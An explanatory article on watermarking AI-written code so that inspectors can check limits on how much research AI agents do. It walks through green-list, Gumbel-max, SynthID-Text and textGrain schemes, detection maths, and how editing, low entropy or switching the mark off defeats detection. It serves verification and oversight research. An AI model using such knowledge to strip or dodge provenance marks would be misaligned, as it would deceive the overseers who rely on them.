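# Watermarking AI-generated code to show who wrote it

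## The problem: telling AI-written code from human-written code

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the choices a language model makes as it writes. Readers do not notice it, but a program with the right secret number can test for it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described an influential early version, motivated by concerns about fake news, election manipulation, and cheating on essays and coding assignments. The same kind of mark might also help an inspector work out how much of a laboratory's software was written by AI systems.

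It matters whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code because AI companies now use AI-written code to build their next models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models write most of the code at the major AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The evidence for a speed-up is mixed. IFP, a Washington think tank, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own tests pointed to a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. Still, in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to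 support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development.

### An inspector opens a repository

Suppose several states sign an agreement limiting how much AI research AI agents may do. The agreement might cap the agents' share of the work, or require a waiting period before a new model may help with research. An inspector visits a laboratory, examines its code, and has to say which changes agents wrote. The inspected party is the laboratory or the state behind it.

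Laboratories keep their code in repositories, which store files along with the history of every change to them. Each saved set of changes is called a commit, and it records the lines added and removed, a name, a date and a short message. For example, a commit under an engineer's name might change twelve lines in the file that controls how fast a model learns, with the message "fix warm-up schedule". A large project can have many thousands of commits.

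The name on a commit is weak evidence of who wrote the code. Git, the most widely used version control system, takes the name from a setting on the machine that makes the commit and cannot check who or what produced the text. An AI coding agent working on an engineer's computer will commit under the engineer's name unless someone has configured it otherwise.

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop. An engineer gives it a task, such as "make the data loader faster". The model writes text that includes a command, such as one to open a file, replace some lines or run the tests. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. This repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops. The agent may then commit the change itself. The engineer may also step in halfway, keep two thirds of what the agent wrote, rewrite the rest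 and commit it all as one change. The inspector sees only the finished change, with one name on it.

Reading the code more carefully does not necessarily help. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a loop that adds up an array, `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`, which a competent human and a competent model will both write. They say it is "fundamentally hard" to tell which of the two wrote it, because the first few symbols largely determine the rest.

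A limit on agents differs in this respect from the research limits that people have studied most closely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Several involve code. Inspectors could have an AI system screen all of a laboratory's code for forbidden work, or require the laboratory to keep records of code changes, perhaps in a cryptographically signed ledger, and hand them over on request. The list does not include watermarks. The closest idea is for inspectors to run AI-text detectors over training data if an agreement restricts synthetic data.

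The omission makes sense for the agreement Scher had in mind, which forbids research on certain subjects, no matter who does it. A reviewer can often tell the subject from the code, for example when it implements a novel training algorithm. But under a limit on agents, the same twelve lines could be allowed if the engineer wrote them and count against the laboratory if an agent did. The lines do the same thing in either case, so the inspector needs other evidence of whether an agent wrote them.

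Even a perfect trace in code would miss some of the research that AI agents do. IFP describes AI research as requiring both software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. An agent that picked every experiment but had humans write the code would leave no mark in it. The inspector can also only check the repositories she is shown. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any research ban, and a mark in code would not help find them. The scenario therefore concerns a known laboratory that has agreed to let inspectors in but might be tempted to understate how much its agents do.

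### Is any such agreement in force?

As of early December 2026, the agreement in the scenario is hypothetical, and even the closest drafts are only proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty that would use legal bans and several layers of verification to stop research leading towards AI far more capable than humans. They say the political will for it does not yet exist.

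Recent diplomacy bears them out. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and set up a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI, but analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, the two agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but this agreement does not address who writes code in research laboratories.

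The United States has voluntary commitments. Six AI firms signed an accord with the White House in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is probably the closest real thing to the supposed limit. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise and dismisses 14 days as wildly inadequate.

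To check compliance with the 14-day rule, an inspector might need to know which model wrote a change and when. Knowing that AI wrote it would not be enough, because Anthropic's older models may go on writing research code throughout the two weeks. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and he calls this the key step for making any such commitment verifiable. To be useful, a watermark would have to provide information that these evaluators could not get more easily in other ways, or give them a way to check what the staff tell them.

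A binding limit on agents could still emerge. IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and suggests replacing it with thresholds for specific automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. If negotiators based such a threshold on how much work agents do, someone would have to measure that work.

### How a model chooses its next token

Language models write in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol such as a bracket. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. To write the next token, the model uses the user's request and its own output so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

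Suppose a model is writing a function to compute an average and must name the function's input, and only three names are possible: `values` with a score of 2, `numbers` with 1 and `data` with 0. Raising e to each score gives about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 11.1. Dividing by that total gives `values` a probability of about 67%, `numbers` 24% and `data` 9%. The software that runs the model usually picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token, though it can also be set to take the most likely token every time. With random picking, the same request may name the input `values` once and `numbers` the next time. The program does the same thing either way, as long as the rest of the function uses the same name.

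A statistical watermark uses that freedom. The software that runs the model steers the draws with a secret number, called the key, so that the choices form a pattern over many tokens. A detector, a program that also has the key, can later score text for that pattern. A single token proves nothing, since `numbers` is an ordinary name for an input, but the evidence builds up over dozens or hundreds of such choices.

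The mark is therefore part of the code and adds no comments, odd characters or extra files. Anyone who copies the function into another project copies the mark too.

### Four things that are not watermarks

People often group watermarks with other kinds of evidence about where code came from. Suppose an agent wrote a function that shuffles training data, and the inspector wants to trace it.

The simplest evidence would be a label in the commit, such as a line in the message reading "written with an AI agent", which anyone can read without a key. A label works well among people who want to be open about their tools, but anyone who wants to hide them can delete it or configure the agent never to add it, without changing the code. The label is also left behind when someone copies the code elsewhere.

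Signed file metadata is harder to fake. The company that runs the model could attach a record of which model wrote the file and when, along with a digital signature. Only the holder of a private key can compute the signature, but anyone can check it. A valid signature is stronger evidence than any statistical score, but it covers only one exact version of the file. If the engineer renames a variable in the shuffling function, the check fails, and if she deletes the record, nothing in the file shows that it ever existed. A watermark fades more gradually because most of the marked choices survive a small edit.

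A provider's log is another kind of evidence, stored on the provider's servers without changing the code. The inspector could send the shuffling function to the company that runs the model and ask whether it matches any logged output. This can work well if the log is complete and the company cooperates. Scher discusses the related idea of screening everything that models on monitored chips read and write, and sees little difficulty in adding AI research to the uses that companies already screen for. The large difficulty is proving to outsiders that the screening misses nothing.

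Lastly, the inspector could guess the author from style. A program trained on many examples of human and AI code might flag the shuffling function as AI-written because it has a comment above every line and handles errors that could never occur. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, distinguish such detectors, which infer whether a text resembles a model's output, from watermarks, which are signals added on purpose. Guessing from style has a big advantage for an inspector because the inspected party does not have to cooperate. But a tidy human programmer's code may look like a machine's, and how often the guess is wrong depends on whose code the program was trained on. With a watermark, the designer can, at least in principle, work out in advance how often unmarked text should pass the test by chance.

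Phan and colleagues see watermarks as one part of a larger system that also includes metadata, signatures and access logs. That seems right for inspections too. The reason to add a watermark is that it might still be in the code when the metadata is gone and the logs can't be accessed.

### What the inspector needs to know

Whether the watermark would be there depends on three things, and the most basic is whether code can carry one at all. A watermark needs places where the model could reasonably have written something else. The model could have given an input a different name, but it had little choice in most of the summing loop, and much code is more like the loop.

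Weeks or months may pass between when an agent writes a function and when an inspector checks it for a watermark. In that time, programmers rename things, formatters rearrange the layout, and someone may ask another model to rewrite the file. Phan and colleagues warn that a mark that is easy to detect in fresh output may become weak or ambiguous after several such changes, so tests on unedited output give only an upper limit on how well a detector will work in practice.

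The software that runs the model adds the watermark, so whoever controls that software can presumably leave it out. If so, a laboratory running its own models could switch the watermark off before an inspector arrives, and the method could work only where the laboratory gets its AI from an outside provider that keeps the watermark on. Scher's examples of organisations that would need close monitoring under a research ban include OpenAI and Anthropic, which both run their own models.

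## How a watermark is written and read

Engineers can use a key to steer a model's choice of tokens in several ways. The easiest to understand is the green-list method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

### Writing with a green list

Take the earlier model that has to name a function's input and gives `values` a score of 2, `numbers` 1 and `data` 0. Before settling on a name, the software does four things:

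1. It feeds the key and the preceding token, here an opening bracket, into a hash function, which turns them into a scrambled number. The same inputs always give the same number, but nobody can predict it without the key.
2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and split it into a green list and a red list. A setting called γ (gamma) fixes the green share, often at one half.
3. It adds a constant, δ (delta), to the score of every green token.
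4. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax and draws a token as usual.

Say δ is 2 and `numbers` is the only green name of the three. Its score rises to 3, which lifts its probability from 24% to 71%, while `values` falls from 67% to 26%. After a different token the split is different, and `numbers` is as likely to be red as green. No word therefore turns up suspiciously often across the whole text, and a reader can't notice the watermark.

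Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that never picks a red token. It leaves a very strong mark, but it breaks any text where only one token fits. In their example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the strict rule would forbid "Obama" about half the time. In code, it would sometimes forbid the closing bracket that a line needs to run. The softer rule avoids this. If the right token has a score of 12 and the only alternative has 2, adding 2 to the alternative's score still leaves the right token with more than 99.9% of the probability. The code stays correct, but that token carries no mark because the key didn't influence it.

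### Reading it back

The detector needs the text, the key and the program that cuts text into tokens. It does not need the model, so a laboratory can let an inspector test its code without revealing the model to her. For each token in the text, the detector hashes the preceding token with the key, rebuilds the green list for that position and checks whether the token is on it.

Someone who writes without the key will hit the green list by luck, with a chance of γ at each token. Over T tokens, luck gives γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the detector counts G green tokens, the z-score is

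z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose a passage of prose has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 140 green tokens. An unmarked passage would have 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The count is 40 above that average, or about 5.7 standard deviations (z ≈ 5.7). About one in 130 million unmarked passages would score that high.

A count of 140 is ordinary for marked prose. If every token were an even choice between two words, a δ of 2 would make about 138 of the 200 green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the same settings to have a small model, OPT-1.3B, write 200-token passages in the style of news articles, which averaged 159.5 green tokens.

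### False alarms

The detector flags a text as watermarked if its z-score reaches a chosen threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use 4, which a 200-token passage reaches with 129 green tokens. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts (the false positive rate). In their test, it flagged 98.4% of marked texts (the detection rate). Most of those it missed were passages that left the model few choices, such as text it had memorised.

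The false positive rate matters more to an inspector, who may test a whole repository, than to a teacher with one suspicious essay. With 100,000 unmarked functions, a threshold of 4 produces about three false alarms. A false positive rate of 1% would produce a thousand, and the laboratory would have to explain each of them. OpenAI aimed for a 1% rate in the detection figures it published for its own watermark, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the marked code.

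The formula also assumes that each token is independent evidence, which is wrong when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so an article that uses his full name thirty times collects thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. Code has many such pairs. A Python file, for instance, may contain `self` followed by a full stop hundreds of times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each distinct pair only once. This prevents false alarms caused by repetition, but a 200-token function may then have far fewer than 200 tokens to count.

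*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), which examines seven text watermarks, replaces the z-score with an exact calculation of the odds and counts each pair of tokens once. The guaranteed false positive rate for green lists still depends on the assumption that the lists after different tokens are independent.

False alarms can also come in clusters when an inspector tests many files from the same laboratory. The randomness in the formula comes from the choice of key, since programmers' habits are not random. Once someone has chosen the key, the colours are fixed. If the key happens to make many of the phrases that the laboratory's engineers often use green, all of their files will score somewhat high. An inspector could check for this by running the detector on code that the laboratory wrote before it had any watermarked model.

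### Changing only the source of randomness

Green lists make the model more likely, on average, to pick choices it would otherwise favour less. The three names for the function's input can be coloured in eight ways. Averaged over all eight, with δ at 2, the probability of `values` drops from 67% to 59%, while `numbers` rises from 24% to about 29% and `data` from 9% to 12%. This shift is harmless for the name of an input, but elsewhere in a program the less favoured choice may be a bug.

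An unbiased watermark, also called distortion-free, avoids this drawback. Each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, is exactly the one the model gave it.

The software already needs random numbers to draw tokens, so an unbiased scheme can compute those numbers from the key and the preceding tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves still seem random to the players, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can tell that the moves came from its digits.

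Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Under his rule, known as Gumbel-max, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token.

Suppose the model gives `values` a probability of 75% and `numbers` 25%. The exponents are then 1/0.75, or about 1.33, for `values` and 4 for `numbers`. If the key produces an R of 0.6 for `values` and 0.3 for `numbers`, the results are about 0.51 and 0.01, and the software writes `values`. At another place in the program, the key might produce 0.5 and 0.9. The results are then about 0.40 and 0.66, and the software writes `numbers`. The higher exponent makes the result for `numbers` smaller, so `numbers` needs an unusually large R to be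 chosen.

With this handicap, each token wins with the probability the model gave it. If R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that R^(1/p) stays below some value u is u^p. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1−p, the chance that the first one wins is the integral of p·u^(p−1)·u^(1−p) for u from 0 to 1. The powers of u cancel, and the answer is p. Over many keys, `values` therefore wins 75% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

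To read the mark, the detector recomputes R for each token in the text and gives the token a score of −ln(1−R), which is large when R is close to 1. In unmarked text the scores average 1, because R has nothing to do with what the writer chose. In marked text the average is higher, because the generator tended to choose tokens with a large R. If each of a passage's 200 tokens were an even choice between two words, the scores would total about 200 in an unmarked passage, with a standard deviation of about 14, and about 300 in a marked one, which is seven standard deviations above chance. On the same choices, a green list with a δ of 2 would reach only about 5.4 standard deviations, even though it distorts the model's probabilities.

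### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. This method also leaves token probabilities unchanged on average, but picks each token through a knockout tournament.

In a small tournament, the software draws four candidates from the model's probabilities and may draw the same token more than once. Say it draws `values`, `numbers`, `values` and `data`. For each round, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. In the first round, `values` scores 0 and the other two names score 1, so `numbers` beats the first `values` and `data` beats the second. In the final, the new scores are 1 for `numbers` and 0 for `data`, so the software writes `numbers`. If two candidates have the same score, a random draw decides between them.

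A tournament with one round shows why this is unbiased. Suppose the model considers two tokens equally likely and the software draws two candidates. If the key gives the first token a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, the second wins only when it is drawn both times, which happens a quarter of the time. The first token's probability rises from 50% to 75%. A key that reverses the scores lowers it to 25%, and half of all keys give both tokens the same score and change nothing, so the average over all keys is still 50%.

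The detector looks up the scores of the tokens in the text, which average one half in unmarked text and more in marked text. Each extra round adds evidence but leaves less randomness in the choice of token. According to Google's *SynthID* documentation, the operator sets the number of rounds by how many keys it supplies. A separate setting, with a recommended value of 5, controls how much preceding text the scores depend on. A higher value makes the mark easier to detect but more fragile, because changing one token alters the scores of more of the tokens after it.

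Google supplies a detector that labels text as "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and the operator adjusts two thresholds to get the error rates it wants. The detector is trained on example texts, which is a slight disadvantage for inspections compared with counting green tokens, because the error rates on a laboratory's code could depend on whether the examples included similar code.

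Users do not seem to notice the mark. Anthropic cites a test in which Google served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

### The trouble with a fixed key

"Unbiased" describes an average over keys, but a company that wants to detect its own text has to reuse one key or a few. With Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding tokens determine each next token, so a user who asks the same question twice under the same key gets the same answer. An engineer who runs one prompt ten times to get different versions of a function and keep the fastest would get ten identical functions.

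When a short run of tokens recurs within one answer, the software computes the same numbers and is more likely to choose the same continuation. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) note in *TextSeal2* that such runs often recur in code. The usual remedy is to draw ordinary random numbers from the second occurrence on, which leaves the tokens chosen with them unmarked.

For whole answers to vary, the software has to add back some real randomness. Meta's TextSeal switches at random between two keys. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, also uses several secret keys. OpenAI's textGrain, which appeared in October 2026, keeps a single key but limits how much that key can determine.

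### How textGrain sets its budget

OpenAI measures the limit in entropy, which is how open a choice is. An even choice between two tokens has one bit of entropy, and a choice with only one possible outcome has none. The operator sets a budget β (beta), the largest share of this entropy that the key may use.

*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (roughly, "AI's words now carry a secret sign"; 樊, 2026), *China Science Daily*'s interview with textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, gives an example. A model completing "The weather today is" assigns equal probability to "warm" and "cold". Under half of the keys, the probability of "warm" becomes 70%, and under the other half it becomes 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, so the mark is unbiased, and both words remain possible under every key. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the key removes about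 12% of the entropy. A 90–10 split would remove about 53%, and Gumbel-max, in which the key fully determines the word, would remove all of it.

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so the procedure is more elaborate. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into blocks, much as it would for a green list. It also uses them to fill a table with random scores, with a row for each block and a fixed number of columns, and to select one of the columns. The software then adjusts the probability of each block, favouring those with high scores in the selected column. Each block's adjusted probability, averaged over all the columns, must equal the probability that the model gave it, which makes the mark unbiased. Finally, the software uses fresh random numbers to draw a block, then draws a token from that block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

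This is an optimal transport problem, a type of problem that was originally about finding the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another. Here, π(b, j) is the joint probability of block b and column j, and G(b, j) is the score in that cell of the table. The software searches for the π that maximizes the sum of π(b, j)·G(b, j) over all cells, with the constraint that knowing the column may reduce the uncertainty about the block by at most β times the entropy of the next token. When β is 0, the key has no influence and there is no watermark.

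The detector rebuilds the table from the key and looks up the score of each token's block. It converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, then adds up the logarithms as the Gumbel-max detector does.

Preserving variety in a model's output limits how much evidence a detector can gather. Sander and colleagues show that no unbiased scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes from the choice. They also compared several schemes at the same level of variety, using 200-token answers from the open model Qwen3.5-9B and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detectors found 89% of the answers marked with SynthID-Text, 89% of those marked with textGrain and 91% of those marked with Meta's new TextSeal2. The team works for Meta and ran its competitors' methods itself, but its own scheme was only slightly ahead, and the differences are within the margin of error.

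The gaps were much wider with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once and replaces the first one it rejects. The replacement has to come from a different set of probabilities, and the older schemes either lose the mark there or switch to another key. Detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, while TextSeal2, which was built for speculative decoding, stayed at 89%. OpenAI's own method for speculative decoding brought textGrain back up to 84%, but the model then produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. A detection rate measured on one system may therefore not hold on another that runs the same model with the same watermark.

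### What the design costs when people edit the text

In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), two statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania, worked out how well textGrain can be detected after people change the text. They treat an edited text as a mixture of tokens that still depend on the key and tokens that do not. They then ask how small the marked share can become before no detector can tell the text from an unmarked one.

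How easily a detector can find Gumbel-max and textGrain marks depends on how predictable the text is. Let n be the number of tokens that the detector scores. Suppose a share of about n^(−p) of them still carries the mark, and the model's most likely token has a probability of about 1 − n^(−q) at each step. A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. As texts get longer, a detector can find a Gumbel-max mark whenever 2p + q is less than 1, but it can find a textGrain mark only when 2p + 2q is less than 1. The two conditions are the same when q is 0, and textGrain's is stricter when q is larger.

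For example, in a file of 10,000 tokens where the model's most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, the shortfall of 0.1 corresponds to a q of 1/4. Under Gumbel-max, p can then be as high as 3/8, so the mark is detectable as long as it survives in about 3% of the tokens. Under textGrain, p can be at most 1/4, so the mark has to survive in about 10%. These percentages only indicate the rough scale, because the theory describes very long texts and ignores constant factors. Still, the gap between the two methods is largest where the model has few real choices, as it does in much code.

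Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the table's fixed number of columns rather than to the entropy budget, which deliberately weakens the key's influence. They construct a simple unbiased scheme that uses the same amount of entropy and remains detectable in cases where textGrain does not. This fits with an earlier paper on the optimal transport method that textGrain builds on. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) proves that a scheme of this type turns into Gumbel-max as the number of columns grows without limit. OpenAI could therefore recover some of the loss by adding columns, but this would require more computation for every token. It would also need a different detector, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that adding up the scores, as OpenAI does, doesn't take advantage of the extra columns. They propose a replacement that uses the same scores and looks for an excess of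 high scores at several levels.

These results are compatible with textGrain's strong performance in Meta's tests. Those tests used unedited answers and compared schemes at equal variety, whereas the theory's benchmark, plain Gumbel-max, allows no variety. But the theory of edited text is closer to what an inspector will face when she arrives months after the code was written.

### Where the mark is made

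All of these schemes act when each token is picked, after the model has computed its scores. They don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model doesn't need to be retrained. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude's watermark also works only at the sampling layer, the part of the software that picks the tokens.

With Google's published software, adding the mark takes one extra setting. The operator loads a model, writes a configuration that contains the keys, and passes the configuration to the command that generates text. Google advises operators to store the configuration securely, since anyone who obtains it could easily copy the watermark. Without the configuration, the same command and model produce ordinary, unmarked text. An engineer who uses a model through an outside company's service never runs that command and receives tokens that the company's software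 has already picked.

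## Why code leaves little room for a watermark

A model has fewer real choices when writing code than when writing a news article, where they come every few words. A short function may not contain enough choices for a detector to tell whether an agent or an engineer wrote it.

### Entropy in bits

Entropy measures how open a choice is. If the model could write any of several tokens, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

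H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose the model is naming a variable and gives each of four names a probability of 0.25. Since log₂ 0.25 is −2, each name contributes 0.5 bits, and the choice has 2 bits of entropy. Now suppose the model has to close a bracket, and it gives the closing bracket a probability of 99% and one other token the remaining 1%. The bracket contributes about 0.014 bits and the other token about 0.066, for a total of 0.08 bits. About 25 such brackets would have as much entropy as one variable name.

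The evidence a detector can collect depends on entropy. For the Gumbel-max method, *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which each bit of entropy raises the expected detection score by at least 0.45. The variable name therefore adds at least 0.89 and the bracket only about 0.04. A single token's score varies by about 1 through chance alone, so the bracket's contribution is too small to distinguish from random variation.

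An unbiased watermark also can't gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. A z-score of 4 corresponds to a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 32,000, or 15 bits of evidence, since 2^15 is 32,768. A passage therefore needs about 15 bits of entropy in total before any detector could catch an unbiased watermark almost every time at that rate. In theory, eight variable names with four equally likely options each would be enough, compared with about 185 of the brackets.

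### The loop that anyone would write

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the summing loop `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]` and the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as examples of text with very little entropy after the first few tokens. They describe two problems with watermarking such text.

One reason code leaves little room for a watermark is that people and models write the same code, so a detector that flagged a loop written by an agent would also flag the same loop wherever an engineer had written it.

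The other problem is that forcing a different token would put an odd word into the sentence about the fox and might stop the loop from running. The softer green-list rule mostly avoids this, but only by leaving such tokens unmarked.

### Habit, grammar and working code

Parts of the loop could have been written differently, though, without changing what the program does. The counter could have been `k`, `i++` could have been `++i`, and `sum+=array[i]` could have been `sum=sum+array[i]`. A token can be hard to change for three different reasons, which discussions of code watermarks often group together as "low entropy".

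Programmers have named the counter `i` for decades, so a model trained on their code gives that name nearly all of the probability. This kind of predictability depends more on the model and its settings than on the code. One such setting is the temperature, a number by which the software divides the model's scores before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. In tests of TextSeal2 by Sander and colleagues on ordinary prose, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cut the detection rate for 200-token answers from 91% to 56%. If the operator sets the model to take the most likely token every time, no randomness remains for an unbiased watermark to use.

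A programming language's grammar strictly limits what can come next. After `array[i`, the programmer may close the bracket or continue the expression, for example with `+1`, but a semicolon would stop the program from compiling. Raising the model's temperature at that point would cause more errors without creating more room for a watermark. Grammar alone still leaves many options in other places. After `sum+=`, it allows any number, variable or function call, but nearly all of them would be wrong.

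Code can be grammatical and still not work. Writing `i<=n` instead of `i<n` in a loop over an array of `n` elements is grammatical, but it makes the loop read one element past the end. If a model gives `<` a probability of 60% and `<=` 40%, the choice has 0.97 bits of entropy, almost as much as a coin toss. By entropy, this is one of the freest choices in the function, although only one of the options is correct. Averaged over keys, an unbiased watermark leaves the chance of the bug at 40%, while a green list with a δ of 2 raises it to about 46% when the two symbols have different colours.

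Because the code has to work, an early choice can also fix later ones. Once the model has named a function's input `values`, it must write `values` each time it uses that input, so a name that appears six times gives the model only one choice. Often the model can't choose even the first time, because other files or a test already refer to the input by a particular name.

A parser can list the tokens that grammar allows, but checking whether a change breaks the program may require running it. Watermarks designed for code differ in which constraint they try to get around, the grammar or the need to keep the program working.

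### Spike entropy

For green lists, Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a measure that responds to spikes, where one token towers over the rest. They define the spike entropy of a choice as

S = p₁/(1 + mp₁) + p₂/(1 + mp₂) + …

where m is a constant that depends on the green share γ and the boost δ. With half the vocabulary green and a δ of 2, m is about 0.76. A token that is completely certain then has a spike entropy of 0.568, the lowest possible value. The bracket at 99% has 0.574, barely more. The variable name with four equally likely options has 0.84, and a choice among a great many equally likely tokens comes close to 1.

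They then prove that, at these settings, a marked text of T tokens with an average spike entropy of S has an expected number of green tokens of at least 0.88 × S × T. This guarantees a 74% chance of a green token for the variable name but only 50.6% for the bracket, which is hardly better than luck.

The news-style passages in their experiment had an average spike entropy of 0.807, which guarantees an average of about 142 green tokens out of 200. The actual average was 159.5, so the limit is cautious, but it does show which passages are hard to detect. When the researchers set aside the quarter of the passages with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all 375 that remained.

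Code can fall well below that average. If four-fifths of a function's tokens were like the bracket and one-fifth like the variable name, its average spike entropy would be about 0.63. The formula would then guarantee only 111 green tokens out of 200, compared with the 100 that an unmarked function would have by chance.

### A function of 200 tokens

A simplified example shows the effect on a detector. Suppose a function has 200 tokens, of which 160 are forced and 40 are free, and half the vocabulary is green. The key doesn't affect the forced tokens, so about 80 of them are green by chance. Suppose also that marking makes 36 of the 40 free tokens green. This is generous, since a δ of 2 would average only about 35 even if each free choice were among a huge number of equally likely tokens.

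The detector counts G = 80 + 36 = 116 green tokens. An unmarked function would have 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so

z = (116 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 2.3

About one in 80 unmarked functions scores that high by chance. If an inspector used this score as her threshold in a repository with 100,000 unmarked functions, she would get about 1,200 false alarms. If she kept the threshold at 4, she would catch only about 3% of marked functions like this one.

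Detection improves slowly as the code gets longer. In a sample of T tokens, the expected excess of green tokens is 0.08T and the standard deviation is 0.5√T. The expected z-score is therefore 0.16√T, which reaches the threshold of 4 at 625 tokens. At that length, the detector would still miss about half of the marked samples, because random variation puts their scores below the threshold. To catch 95%, it would need about 1,200 tokens.

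A commit that changes twelve lines might contain 120 tokens, which would give a z-score of about 1.8. The inspector could test several commits together, which works well if an agent wrote all of them. If an agent wrote only half of the combined code, the excess halves and the length needed for a z-score of 4 quadruples, to 2,500 tokens.

The calculation also assumes that every token counts, which is optimistic because a well-designed detector counts a repeated sequence only once. Sander and colleagues used a watermark in which each token's score depends on the three tokens before it. A three-token sequence appearing for the second time preceded 2.3% of positions in long prose answers and 11% in short Python programs.

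### How much detection is possible in principle?

An operator can get more evidence from predictable text by accepting more distortion. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* treats watermark design as an optimisation problem with this trade-off, with an emphasis on low-entropy text such as code. Both schemes it proposes let the operator adjust how much distortion to accept in return for easier detection.

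An example with one predictable token shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5%, and the key makes one of them green and the other red. An unbiased watermark can raise the likely token to 100% when it is green, but must then lower it to 90% when it is red, to keep the average at 95%. The model then writes a green token 55% of the time, compared with 64% under a green list with a δ of 2. At those rates, a detector that counts green tokens needs about 1,600 such choices to reach a z-score of 4 with the unbiased watermark, and about 215 with the green list. But the green list also raises the unlikely token's frequency from 5% to 14%, and if that token is a bug, the easier detection isn't worth the extra errors.

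Gumbel-max scores tokens on a finer scale than green or red, so it would need only about 600 of the same choices, without any distortion. Its advantage comes from the rare cases where the model writes an unlikely token. A token with a probability of 1% is chosen only if its keyed number R is very close to 1. Its detection score then averages about 5.2, compared with 1 in unmarked text, so a few such tokens can outweigh hundreds of forced ones.

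Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee derived how uncertain the next token must be for a watermark to be detectable in long, unedited text. For a Gumbel-max mark in a text of n tokens, the combined probability of all tokens other than the most likely one has to be well above 1/n. For a textGrain mark with a fixed number of columns, it has to be well above 1/√n. In a file of 10,000 tokens, these limits are 0.01% and 1%, ignoring constant factors. Reaching the lower limit requires a detector that looks for a small number of very high scores. The usual method of adding up all the scores does no better with Gumbel-max than with textGrain.

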